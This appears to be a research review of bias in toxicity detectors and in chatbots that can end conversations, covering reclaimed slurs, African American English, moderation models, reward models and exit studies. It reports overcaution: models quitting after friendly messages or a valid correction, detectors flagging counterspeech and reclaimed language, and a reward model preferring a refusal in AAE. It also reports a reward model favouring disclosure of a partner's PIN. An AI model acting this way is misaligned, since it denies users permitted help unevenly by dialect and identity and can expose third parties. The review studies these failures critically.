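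Dixon's team used a neural network, which can learn that a word means different things in different sentences. But it learns this only if the training data contains enough harmless uses of the word that treating it as toxic everywhere would cause many errors. Short comments were also more often toxic than long ones, which may have made the network more likely to misjudge a harmless five-word sentence.

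Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by putting 51 identity terms into harmless sentence templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", and hostile ones. They produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The false positive rate varied widely between terms. When the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms harmlessly, the differences between terms shrank by 29%, and the classifier did almost as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The shortage of harmless examples therefore partly caused the bias, though large differences remained.

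### Mock insults and quoted insults

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) studied how toxicity tools treat "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. Its best-known result is that one such tool, Perspective, ranked tweets by contestants on the televised drag queen competition *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. This summary of the result comes from *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024).

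Perspective could have produced this ranking without scoring any tweet wrongly, because Jigsaw had defined toxicity largely as rudeness, and a racist can write politely. But a company that used the score to find hateful users would have looked at the drag queens first. If a toxicity score decides when a chat ends, a user who teases the chatbot in the same style could face a similar risk, although the study did not test this.

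Quoted insults cause a different mistake. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors make this distinction, using hateful statements paired with replies that experts had written to counter them. One reply, which begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", contains the whole hateful claim and rejects it.

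| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The sample was small, with margins of error of about 5 to 10 percentage points, so the order of neighboring rows means little. HateBERT did worst, flagging 22% of the hateful statements and 24% of the replies to them, so it could not tell the two apart.

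The team also asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the hate speech replies for real uses. Across the hate speech and misinformation tests combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. Some replies may have been harder than others in both tasks, but prompts explaining the distinction between use and mention also reduced the errors.

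These experts wrote in clear, complete sentences. A person telling a chatbot about an insult they have just suffered may write quickly and leave out the quotation marks, as people often do in informal text, which could make the mention harder to recognize. However, GPT-4, now an old model, made fewer than half as many false flags as Perspective.

### Reclaimed slurs in tweets by non-binary authors

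Dorn and colleagues tested detectors directly on reclaimed slurs, using a dataset they built and named QueerReclaimLex. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles, and picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank, which gave them 109 templates. Then they filled every blank with each of eight terms, from "queer", which many people now use with pride, to words that are still taboo. This let them vary the slur while keeping the rest of the tweet the same.

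Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated the tweets, with two annotators for each tweet. They rated every tweet once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the tweets harmful under the first assumption and 82.4% under the second.

The annotators' judgments also depended on why the author used the slur. They never judged an in-group author's tweet harmful if it recalled a time when someone had used the slur. When they objected to an in-group author's tweet, it was more often because the author had applied the slur to somebody else. They were also more lenient toward out-group authors who quoted, discussed or condemned a slur.

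The team then gave the tweets to Detoxify, Perspective and three language models. The simplest prompt for the language models contained a definition of harm and the tweet. A fuller prompt also included whether the author was an in-group member and four worked examples with explanations. The table shows the results for in-group authors. Its last column is approximate, calculated from the other figures and the 15.5% share of harmful tweets.

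| Model and prompt | Precision | Harmful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, tweet only | 0.18 | 97% | about 81% |
| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 0.31 | 90% | about 37% |
| LLaMA 2, tweet only | 0.19 | 90% | about 70% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 0.40 | 78% | about 21% |
| Mistral, tweet only | 0.24 | 65% | about 38% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 0.32 | 28% | about 11% |

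With only the tweet to go on, GPT-3.5 was barely more precise than a program that flagged every tweet, which would have had a precision of 0.155. Worked examples made a large difference for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Stating the author's membership without examples did not help LLaMA 2, whose precision was then 0.18. Mistral's precision also improved, but it began to miss most of the harmful tweets.

The detectors were too strict with people who had reclaimed the slurs, but with out-group authors they mostly erred by missing harmful tweets. Given only the tweet, GPT-3.5 flagged 64% of out-group authors' harmful tweets and Mistral flagged 32%. Perspective and Detoxify flagged less than half.

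The choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt contained only the tweet, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The models thus relied on the word much more than the annotators did, although most of the variation in the models' scores came from something else. They relied on it less as the prompt gave more context.

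Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 tweets whose wording made clear that the author was an in-group member, for example by calling the group "us". GPT-3.5's precision fell to 0.05 on these tweets, and the team concluded that the models performed worst where the text gave the clearest clues. That conclusion is too strong, because the reported rates imply that only 15 of the 464 tweets were harmful, and precision drops automatically when harmful tweets are so rare. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless tweets in this subset, compared with about 81% overall. The clues seem to have helped somewhat, but the model still flagged most of the harmless tweets.

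These rates don't apply to ordinary conversation. The dataset includes only tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so the sample consists of difficult cases. Swapping one slur for another can also produce sentences that nobody would write. The design is good for showing what the models react to, but not for estimating how often they would flag a typical non-binary user.

### Disagreement within the communities

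The QueerReclaimLex annotators agreed on 83% of the tweets when they assumed an in-group author and on 69.5% when they assumed an outsider. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement.

The researchers collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur often called the f-word, and "bitch". About half came from Twitter and most of the others from existing datasets of hateful or toxic text. The researchers recruited 21 annotators through the professional networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Each annotator worked on a slur that their own community has reclaimed, and at least six people labeled each post. The annotators said whether the post used the slur in a reclaimed way, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech.

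The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

| Question | f-word | "Bitch" | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
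| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Part of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was meaningless. Personal history also contributed. In interviews, one trans annotator said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. Both people interviewed about "bitch" had grown up hearing it mainly as an attack on women and only later came across its reclaimed uses, for example at college or on social media.

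The results probably differ from QueerReclaimLex's partly because the studies were designed differently. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that seemed harmless and gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues included openly hateful posts and gave no training. The two teams also used different statistics, so their agreement figures are not directly comparable.

Although the annotators in the 2026 study disagreed with one another, they favored reporting more often when they imagined that the author was outside the group the slur targets. For the n-word, they favored reporting in 24% of answers when the author was in-group and 54% when the author was not. The figures were 29% and 56% for the f-word, and 41% and 56% for "bitch". Even when the author was an outsider, almost half the answers were against reporting.

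The team compared these answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each post, they took the gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post. They then averaged the gaps, so a smaller average means a closer match.

| Slur | Gap if the author is in-group | Gap if the author is out-group |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |
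| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The researchers concluded that Perspective scores posts as if the writer were from an out-group. This is clearly true for the n-word, since Perspective gave every post containing it a score of at least 0.40, including friendly ones. The evidence is weak for the other two words. The f-word results are almost equal and those for "bitch" point slightly the other way, so the overall difference comes entirely from the n-word. The method also assumes that Perspective's score is meant to predict the share of people who would report a post.

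Some of the largest errors were unrelated to the author's identity. One post complained about smoking 20 cigarettes at once and used the British slang word for them, which is also an anti-gay slur. Another paraphrased song lyrics. Perspective gave both much higher scores than the annotators' answers justified.

The study is small and its annotators all came through networks for people who work in AI, so it can't show how Black, LGBTQ or female users in general feel about these words. It does suggest that choosing annotators from the right community is not enough to settle the labels, because a different six people might have labeled many of the posts differently.

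### Perspective's shutdown and newer moderation systems

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Researchers will no longer be able to repeat the experiments above on Perspective, and products that depend on it will need another detector.

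Many of the possible replacements are language models that apply a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang, two members of the team behind the 300 posts, used the same posts to test four such moderation systems, each paired with a general-purpose model from the same family. The pairs were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and WildChat, a model based on Llama. Perspective was the older baseline.

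The researchers compared each system's classification of the slur in a post, as reclaimed or derogatory, with the majority view of the annotators. Some moderation systems can't make this distinction. Llama Guard 3, for instance, only marks a text as safe or unsafe and names a category of harm. For these systems, the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory".

A repeat of the test added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. ShieldGemma's policy gained a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Systems that could write answers also had to choose the slur's context from eight categories, such as quotation, sarcasm and counterspeech. The table gives the main results. F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of reclaimed uses the system recognized.

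| System | Recognizing reclaimed use, without definitions | Effect of definitions | Correct context, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Slightly better than Omni-Moderation | Better | 35%, 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | About equal to Llama Guard 3 | Worse | 23%, 30% |
| Gemma 2 | Among the weakest | Better | 25%, 41% |
| WildChat | Better than WildGuard | Worse | 28%, 5% |
| Omni-Moderation | Slightly worse than GPT-4o | Better | 30%, 39% |
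| ShieldGemma | F1 of 0.45 | F1 of 0.64 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | About equal to Llama 3.1 | Cannot use them | Not tested |
| WildGuard | F1 of 0 | Cannot use them | Not tested |
| Perspective | Near the bottom | Cannot use them | Not tested |

Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but WildGuard did worse than its general-purpose counterpart. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses by majority vote, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only with the definitions.

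WildGuard is the most directly relevant to chatbots because it is designed to check people's requests to language models. It flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use as a harmful request. The posts were not requests, so this was outside its intended use, but a user might paste one into a chat or write something very similar.

All the systems performed worst on the n-word. The researchers measured agreement with the majority view using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was at or below 0 for nearly every system, and the highest score was 0.04, from Llama 3.1. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and varied between model families for the f-word. Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates even when the annotators considered the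 use reclaimed.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more than the quality of their judgments. Without definitions, the explanations were based on features of the post, such as emoji or an affectionate tone. When definitions were included, the explanations repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and became much the same for all three slurs.

ShieldGemma improved because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, and the extra sentence in its policy lowered its violation scores. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The lower scores corrected many of the earlier errors but also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse, especially when the abuser used the n-word.

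The prompt with definitions was also the only one that told the models to assume the author was in-group, as the annotators had done when classifying each use. Without that assumption, a model that read an ambiguous post as derogatory may have been answering a different question from the annotators. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the information about the author rather than the definitions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

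The annotators' disagreement also limits how well any system could have done. When Chance and colleagues reduced the question to whether or not a slur was reclaimed, agreement among the annotators was −0.03 for the n-word, 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for "bitch". The systems' results followed much the same order. The systems' poor agreement on the n-word may partly reflect unstable labels. It is therefore weaker evidence of bias against Black users than it first appears, although unstable labels do not excuse a system that flags everything.

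The general-purpose models in the audit are from the 2024 generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. GPT-4 handled quoted hate speech better than Perspective, which is a reason to expect improvement. But even a stronger model can't infer the author's identity from a sentence that doesn't reveal it, so progress may be slower on reclaimed slurs than on quotations.

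### What counts as a false positive

Counting false positives requires first deciding which messages are acceptable. Suppose two of six community members would report a post. A detector that flags it is wrong if the majority decides, but right if one objection is enough to make a post unacceptable. The choice of rule can therefore greatly change the detector's false positive rate.

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's output with the annotators' answers under both rules, using a mismatch score where 0 is a perfect fit. For posts with the n-word by in-group authors, the mismatch was 0.27 when one annotator's wish to report was enough and 0.74 under majority vote. For the f-word it was 0.28 and 0.69. For "bitch" the rule made almost no difference, with scores of 0.36 and 0.38. A developer or a critic could therefore choose the rule that supported their view of Perspective.

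The researchers argue that disagreement is information about how a community understands a word, and that treating it as error discards that information. This is persuasive as an account of language, but it doesn't establish what a company should do with a particular message. One person they interviewed said that removing a post may spare one reader some pain and silence another person who meant no harm, and did not know what a better arrangement would be. The same person said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". Naming one's own identity attacks nobody, so that case is much easier to judge.

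Judging a detector by its own written policy removes part of the difficulty. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A friendly greeting between two Black people that uses a reclaimed slur does not fit that description, even if other Black people dislike the word, so flagging it would be an error under the policy. WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no published definition, so users can't check its decisions this way.

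Anthropic's clause prohibits cruelty toward its models, which narrows the question further. Someone who tells Claude about a slur they heard on the train, or uses a reclaimed slur about themselves, is not being cruel to Claude, even if their community disagrees about the word. A hate speech detector used to enforce such a rule would flag these messages even though the rule does not forbid them. Messages that call the chatbot itself by a reclaimed slur or tease it with mock insults would be harder to judge. The annotators in these studies all judged posts or tweets, so their answers offer little guidance on such messages.

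## When the language model itself judges the user

When a chatbot's own language model decides whether to end a conversation, as with Claude's ending tool, it can use the whole exchange as context. It should therefore avoid some of a detector's mistakes, such as flagging a person who repeats a slur to report it. But it may still be biased because, like detectors, language models are trained on human writing and ratings.

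No published study appears to have tested whether models end conversations more often with some groups of users than with others. Studies of when models end conversations have not varied who the user is, and studies of how models respond to dialect and identity have not given the models a way to leave.

### What the rest of the conversation adds

A rule against abusing a chatbot covers only hostility toward the chatbot, and word-based detectors are bad at finding such hostility. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, in which people tried out and compared chatbots. They searched the users' messages for a list of hostile phrases, and this search mostly flagged different messages from those flagged by OpenAI's moderation system.

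The team then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the flagged messages. Of the messages that only the moderation system had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1% targeted the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic. Of the messages that both methods flagged, only 35% targeted the assistant. Of the messages that matched the list's swear words, 11.5% were hostile swearing at the assistant.

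One of the researchers relabeled 107 items by hand and mostly agreed with Claude, including on all 22 items that were only about whether a message targeted the assistant. This is good evidence for using a language model instead of a word list. But Claude judged each message without the rest of the conversation, so the result doesn't show how much that context would add.

Earlier messages can at least explain why a user is angry. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to write something hostile just after the assistant had apologized, a pattern that held for 20 of 23 chatbots. These users may have been reacting to a mistake rather than to the apology, since assistants often apologize after making one. If the conversation includes three wrong answers before an insult, the model can treat the insult as frustration.

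A model can also ask what the user meant, or try to calm things down, before ending the conversation. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments online, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The chatbots usually stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect. This sometimes improved the conversation, but in many other cases the person gave up. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11% when the researchers changed the chatbots' style, so some hostility depends on how the chatbot behaves.

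A model also has to understand African American English (AAE) to judge its speakers fairly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models whether each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers contained any of five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be". Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well when it could reason before answering, with an F1 score of 0.91. Without reasoning, its best score was 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65.

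A model can recognize a dialect without responding to it well. When the models had to write the next turn of the same conversations, all of them used less AAE than the human speakers had. Gemini with reasoning, the best at spotting AAE, used the least. A longer conversation contains more signs of the user's dialect, so the extra context could correct a misunderstanding, but if the model is prejudiced against AAE, it could also strengthen that prejudice.

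### How bias could return

A model first learns language by predicting text from large collections, a stage called pretraining. Developers filter these collections to remove low-quality or toxic writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes research by Nicholas Deas and colleagues, who found that the filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE. AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, the same research found that much of the remaining AAE is performative and that ordinary spoken dialogue is scarce. A biased toxicity detector can therefore affect a chatbot that never runs one, if the detector was used to filter the chatbot's training data.

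Haq and Saldías also describe a 2024 study of hidden prejudice by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Language models associated fairly positive traits with African Americans when the prompt named their race. When the prompt contained AAE without naming the speaker's race, the models judged the speaker negatively. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained with human feedback, which suggests that the training suppressed open prejudice more than prejudice about dialect.

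Bias can also enter through that feedback. Developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which one is better. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score new answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to convert the prompts and answers into AAE and checked whether each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

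All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAE, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the changed preferences involved refusals. When a prompt asked where to have a sick dog euthanized, one model preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet if the text was in standard English, but a refusal if it was in AAE. Another model made the opposite kind of mistake when a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. It preferred a refusal in standard English, but in AAE it preferred an answer that revealed the number.

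The reward models also gave lower scores to answers in AAE than to the same answers in standard English. This may be partly because the converted text was awkward. AAE-speaking students had rated one conversion method's output 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The result did not hold on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. Nine reward models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the standard English versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. But these texts had no prompts, so they were unlike the reward models' training data.

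When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models still preferred an answer in standard English. Many users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Reward models score a chatbot's answers, not the user's conduct. They could affect when a chatbot ends a conversation if a developer used one to train that decision and it scored leaving too highly after messages in AAE. Mire and colleagues did not test this. Their results show a weakness in one stage of training, but how much it affects a finished chatbot's decisions about users is unknown.

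The instruction that tells a model when to leave can also introduce bias. An instruction to leave when the user is "disrespectful" depends on the model's idea of respect, which may come from formal standard English. An instruction that requires repeated cruelty toward the model and a prior warning depends less on that idea. Small changes in wording can change how cautious a model is. In the test of AAE grammar, De Timmerman and colleagues told each model that it was finding features that weren't there, then had it rewrite its own instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's precision rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but the share of real features it found fell from 92% to 75%.

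### How often models leave

In the most detailed study of models leaving conversations, Ensign and colleagues offered models an exit through a tool, an agreed word or an inserted question. The tool and the word were for a model that "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". The question, a well-being check after each reply, asked whether the model had felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or would simply prefer to switch. In every case the researchers told the model that its choice would not affect the conversation, so no chat ended and the study measured only stated choices.

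The study used real conversations from two collections. WildChat contains chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their data, and ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Three open models, from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Zhipu's GLM families, each wrote a new reply to every user message. A conversation counted as an exit if the model chose to leave at least once. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

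The true rates are probably lower because the earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In a separate test, models left the conversation up to four times as often after another model's reply as after their own, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

The inserted well-being check also caused false exits. The team examined 8,319 WildChat cases in which the small Qwen model had chosen to leave, and in 22% of them it had misunderstood the check. If the user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might treat the check as another text to translate. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only 3 of the 1,852 false exits, and letting it reason before confirming caught 166.

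After both corrections, the estimated range is 0.06% to 7%. For example, a raw rate of 20% becomes 5% when divided by four, and 3.9% after removing 22% of what remains. The corrections are rough, because a fourfold increase was the largest the team observed and the 22% comes from one model and one method. A false exit here means that the model misread the software's question, which is different from wrongly ending a conversation because it misjudged the user. Nobody checked how many of the other exits were justified by the user's conduct.

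The order of the options could greatly change how often a model left. On 59 neutral prompts, one small model, Hermes 3, left 59% of the time when the inserted question mentioned leaving first and 11% when it mentioned continuing first. Hermes 3 was an outlier that left almost everything, but other models were also sensitive to order. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored one position on some prompts and the other position on others. Rewording an offer mostly changed how often models left, and had less effect on which kinds of conversation they left. Switching between the three methods also changed which prompts they left. A developer who checks for bias with only one method could therefore miss a disparity that another would reveal.

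Some exits followed acceptable behavior. Models sometimes left when a user asked for role play or for several characters in turn, perhaps because people also use role play to get around safety rules. The researchers also list exits after users gave the model a new name, with the example "Can I call you bro?". A person who writes that is probably being friendly. If models tend to leave after friendly, informal messages, people who write informally will lose more conversations, but the study did not compare users.

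After a user correctly pointed out an error, the Qwen model ended the conversation and wrote that this would stop the user from relying on information that might be wrong. A model's stated reasons can be unreliable, but whatever the cause, the user would have lost the conversation for making a valid correction.

The study contains little about abuse. The researchers built a test set of 1,630 single requests to compare many models, and they left out abusive users because abuse usually develops over several messages. They also had no information about users' dialect, race or other characteristics.

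### How newer models respond to repeated abuse

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled part of that gap in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. In July 2026 they tested eight models on harmless tasks such as fixing code and planning. Over five messages, a scripted user went from polite to frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and then kept up the abuse. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

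The models had no tool for ending the conversation, so the researchers looked at what the models wrote. They counted a reply as an announced ending if the model said unconditionally that it would not continue and offered no way to resume. Three other language models labeled the replies by majority vote, and human coders checked a large sample. The table shows the replies to the fifth message.

| Model | Announced an ending | Stepped back without ending | Did some work on the task |
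|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% |

No model announced in the first three turns that it was ending the conversation. The researchers also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never used personal insults. Models announced an ending in 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations about the same tasks. This suggests that the models can distinguish frustration from abuse, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

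Claude Fable 5 said in all 48 conversations that it was still available, but it did some work on the task in only 7. A count of ended conversations would have missed this. If a model treated one group of users more coldly, the difference might appear in the help it gave them before any conversation ended.

Announcing an ending is also different from locking a chat, so the two Claude models with zero rates might still use a real ending tool. With 48 conversations per model, a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The overall rates were similar in English (15.6%) and Chinese (16.7%), though some models had higher rates in English and others in Chinese. Guey and colleagues did not vary the user's dialect or identity, so this comparison provides little evidence about varieties of English.

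### Judging toxicity and emotion in dialect

Before a model ends a conversation over abuse, it must judge the user's words to be abusive. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested that judgment across 60 varieties of ten languages and language groups, including 11 varieties of English. Three small open models rated the toxicity of statements from 1 to 5, and the study compared their ratings with human ones. Translation software or programs that apply grammatical rules produced most of the dialect versions.

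The models matched the human labels only 49% of the time on average, and they did somewhat worse on AAE than on standard English. With the ratings grouped into three levels, Aya-23's accuracy fell from 61.2% on standard English to 57.1% on AAE, and Mistral NeMo's fell from 63.5% to 59.4%.

Faisal and colleagues summarized the effect of dialect with a consistency score, which is high when a model is about as accurate in dialect as in the standard variety. The average was 96%, but a high score can hide the bias that matters when an agent can end conversations, because accuracy doesn't distinguish missed toxic statements from false flags. Suppose a model rates 100 statements, half of them toxic. In standard English it misses 20 toxic statements and wrongly flags nothing. In a dialect it catches every toxic statement but wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so its consistency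 is perfect, but its false positive rate has risen from 0% to 40%. Without separate figures for the two kinds of error, the study can't show whether the models were too harsh on AAE or too lenient.

Research on emotion detection gives a clearer idea of the direction of the bias. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best-performing models, including some based on GPT, wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in texts with many features of AAE. GPT-4o-mini and a related model overlooked joy in AAE texts about 3.5 to 4 times as often as in standard English. A chatbot with these errors could mistake a joke or a warm greeting for hostility. But the models only had to label emotions, and a model that wrongly detects anger might still not end the conversation.

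*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also reports unstable judgments, in six larger open models. The models labeled the sentiment of AAE tweets and their standard English versions differently in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because translation can change a tweet's tone. But filtering out likely translation problems raised Gemma 3's agreement only from 85% to 87% of pairs, so translation errors seem to explain little of that model's inconsistency. The figures do not show which version the models judged more negatively.

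### Stated identity and dialect

Haq and Saldías separately tested how models respond when users state their identity and when users reveal it only through the way they write. They gave models the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts included a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The comparison prompts were in standard English with no biography.

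One of the two models, Qwen, never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Gemma 3. Of its 1,743 refusals, 98% were "soft", meaning that Gemma failed to complete the sentence, for example by asking for the full prompt, but did not cite a policy. The table shows the soft refusals, with approximate rates based on the roughly 2,200 prompts in each group.

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Approximate rate |
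|---|---|---|
| Biography of a Black man | 630 | 29% |
| Biography of a white or Singaporean man (two groups) | 848 | 19% |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías concluded that dialect bypasses a model's safety training and makes it more willing to answer. For AAE, this is true only in comparison with the prompts that contained a biography. The AAE instruction produced slightly more soft refusals than plain standard English did. The biographies had a larger effect. All of them were associated with more refusals, and the one that mentioned a Black man had the most.

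The result is a reason to test both detectors and models that can leave on stated identity as well as dialect, because a system that looks fair on one could be unfair on the other. The study does not show that models would end more conversations with Black users. When a model asks for the full prompt, the user has to send another message, but the request is hardly a judgment of their conduct. Refusals are also a poor proxy for endings, since Ensign and colleagues estimated that models left up to 13% of real conversations without refusing anything. The AAE in the experiment was a single line that no native speaker wrote, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", followed by an instruction and then standard English.

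A user's identity can affect how a chatbot responds even when it doesn't refuse. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied responses to vulnerable users and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with those expressed by men. The topic of conversation affected the responses more than the user's identity did. An experiment on bias in ending conversations therefore has to keep their content the same across groups, or it could mistake an effect of topic for an effect of identity.

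### The missing experiment

A direct test would give models matched conversations that differ only in the user's dialect or stated identity, and count how often the models end each version. The scripts from Guey and colleagues would be a useful start because they already escalate from a polite request to sustained abuse. The test should also include cases likely to confuse a model, such as friendly teasing, swearing at a wrong answer, a reclaimed slur, or a user's account of abuse by someone else.

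AAE speakers should write the AAE versions, preferably as they would type to a chatbot. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that software-generated AAE underestimates the effects of the real dialect. The interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used could supply realistic phrasing, although people don't talk to an interviewer the way they type to a chatbot. Other AAE speakers should then check that both versions have the same meaning and are equally hostile, and decide which conversations break the rule. Without that decision, the experiment could find a difference but could not show how many of the endings were wrongful.

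Another version in standard English with typos would show whether a model reacts to AAE or to any unusual spelling. To test the effect of stated identity separately, the researchers could add a sentence such as "I'm a Black man" or "I'm gay" to one copy of a conversation and a neutral personal detail to the other.

Each model should write all its own replies, because another model's replies can make it leave more often. It should also have an exit that actually closes the chat, with the same instructions the developer uses in the product. The test needs several models because their responses to abuse differed widely. Repeating it with a few different wordings of the exit instructions would show whether a disparity depends on one phrase.

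The main outcome would be whether the model ended the conversation. Researchers should also record warnings, refusals and whether the model kept working on the task, so that they can detect when it stops helping without ending the conversation.

If endings are rare, the experiment has to be large. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates of wrongful endings for the two versions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of acceptable conversations needed in each version is roughly:

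*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If a model wrongly ends 1% of conversations in standard English and 2% in African American English (AAE), detecting the difference takes about 2,300 conversations in each version. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it takes about 23,500. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, so running one script a thousand times would not be enough. Matching the conversations in pairs could reduce the number needed somewhat.

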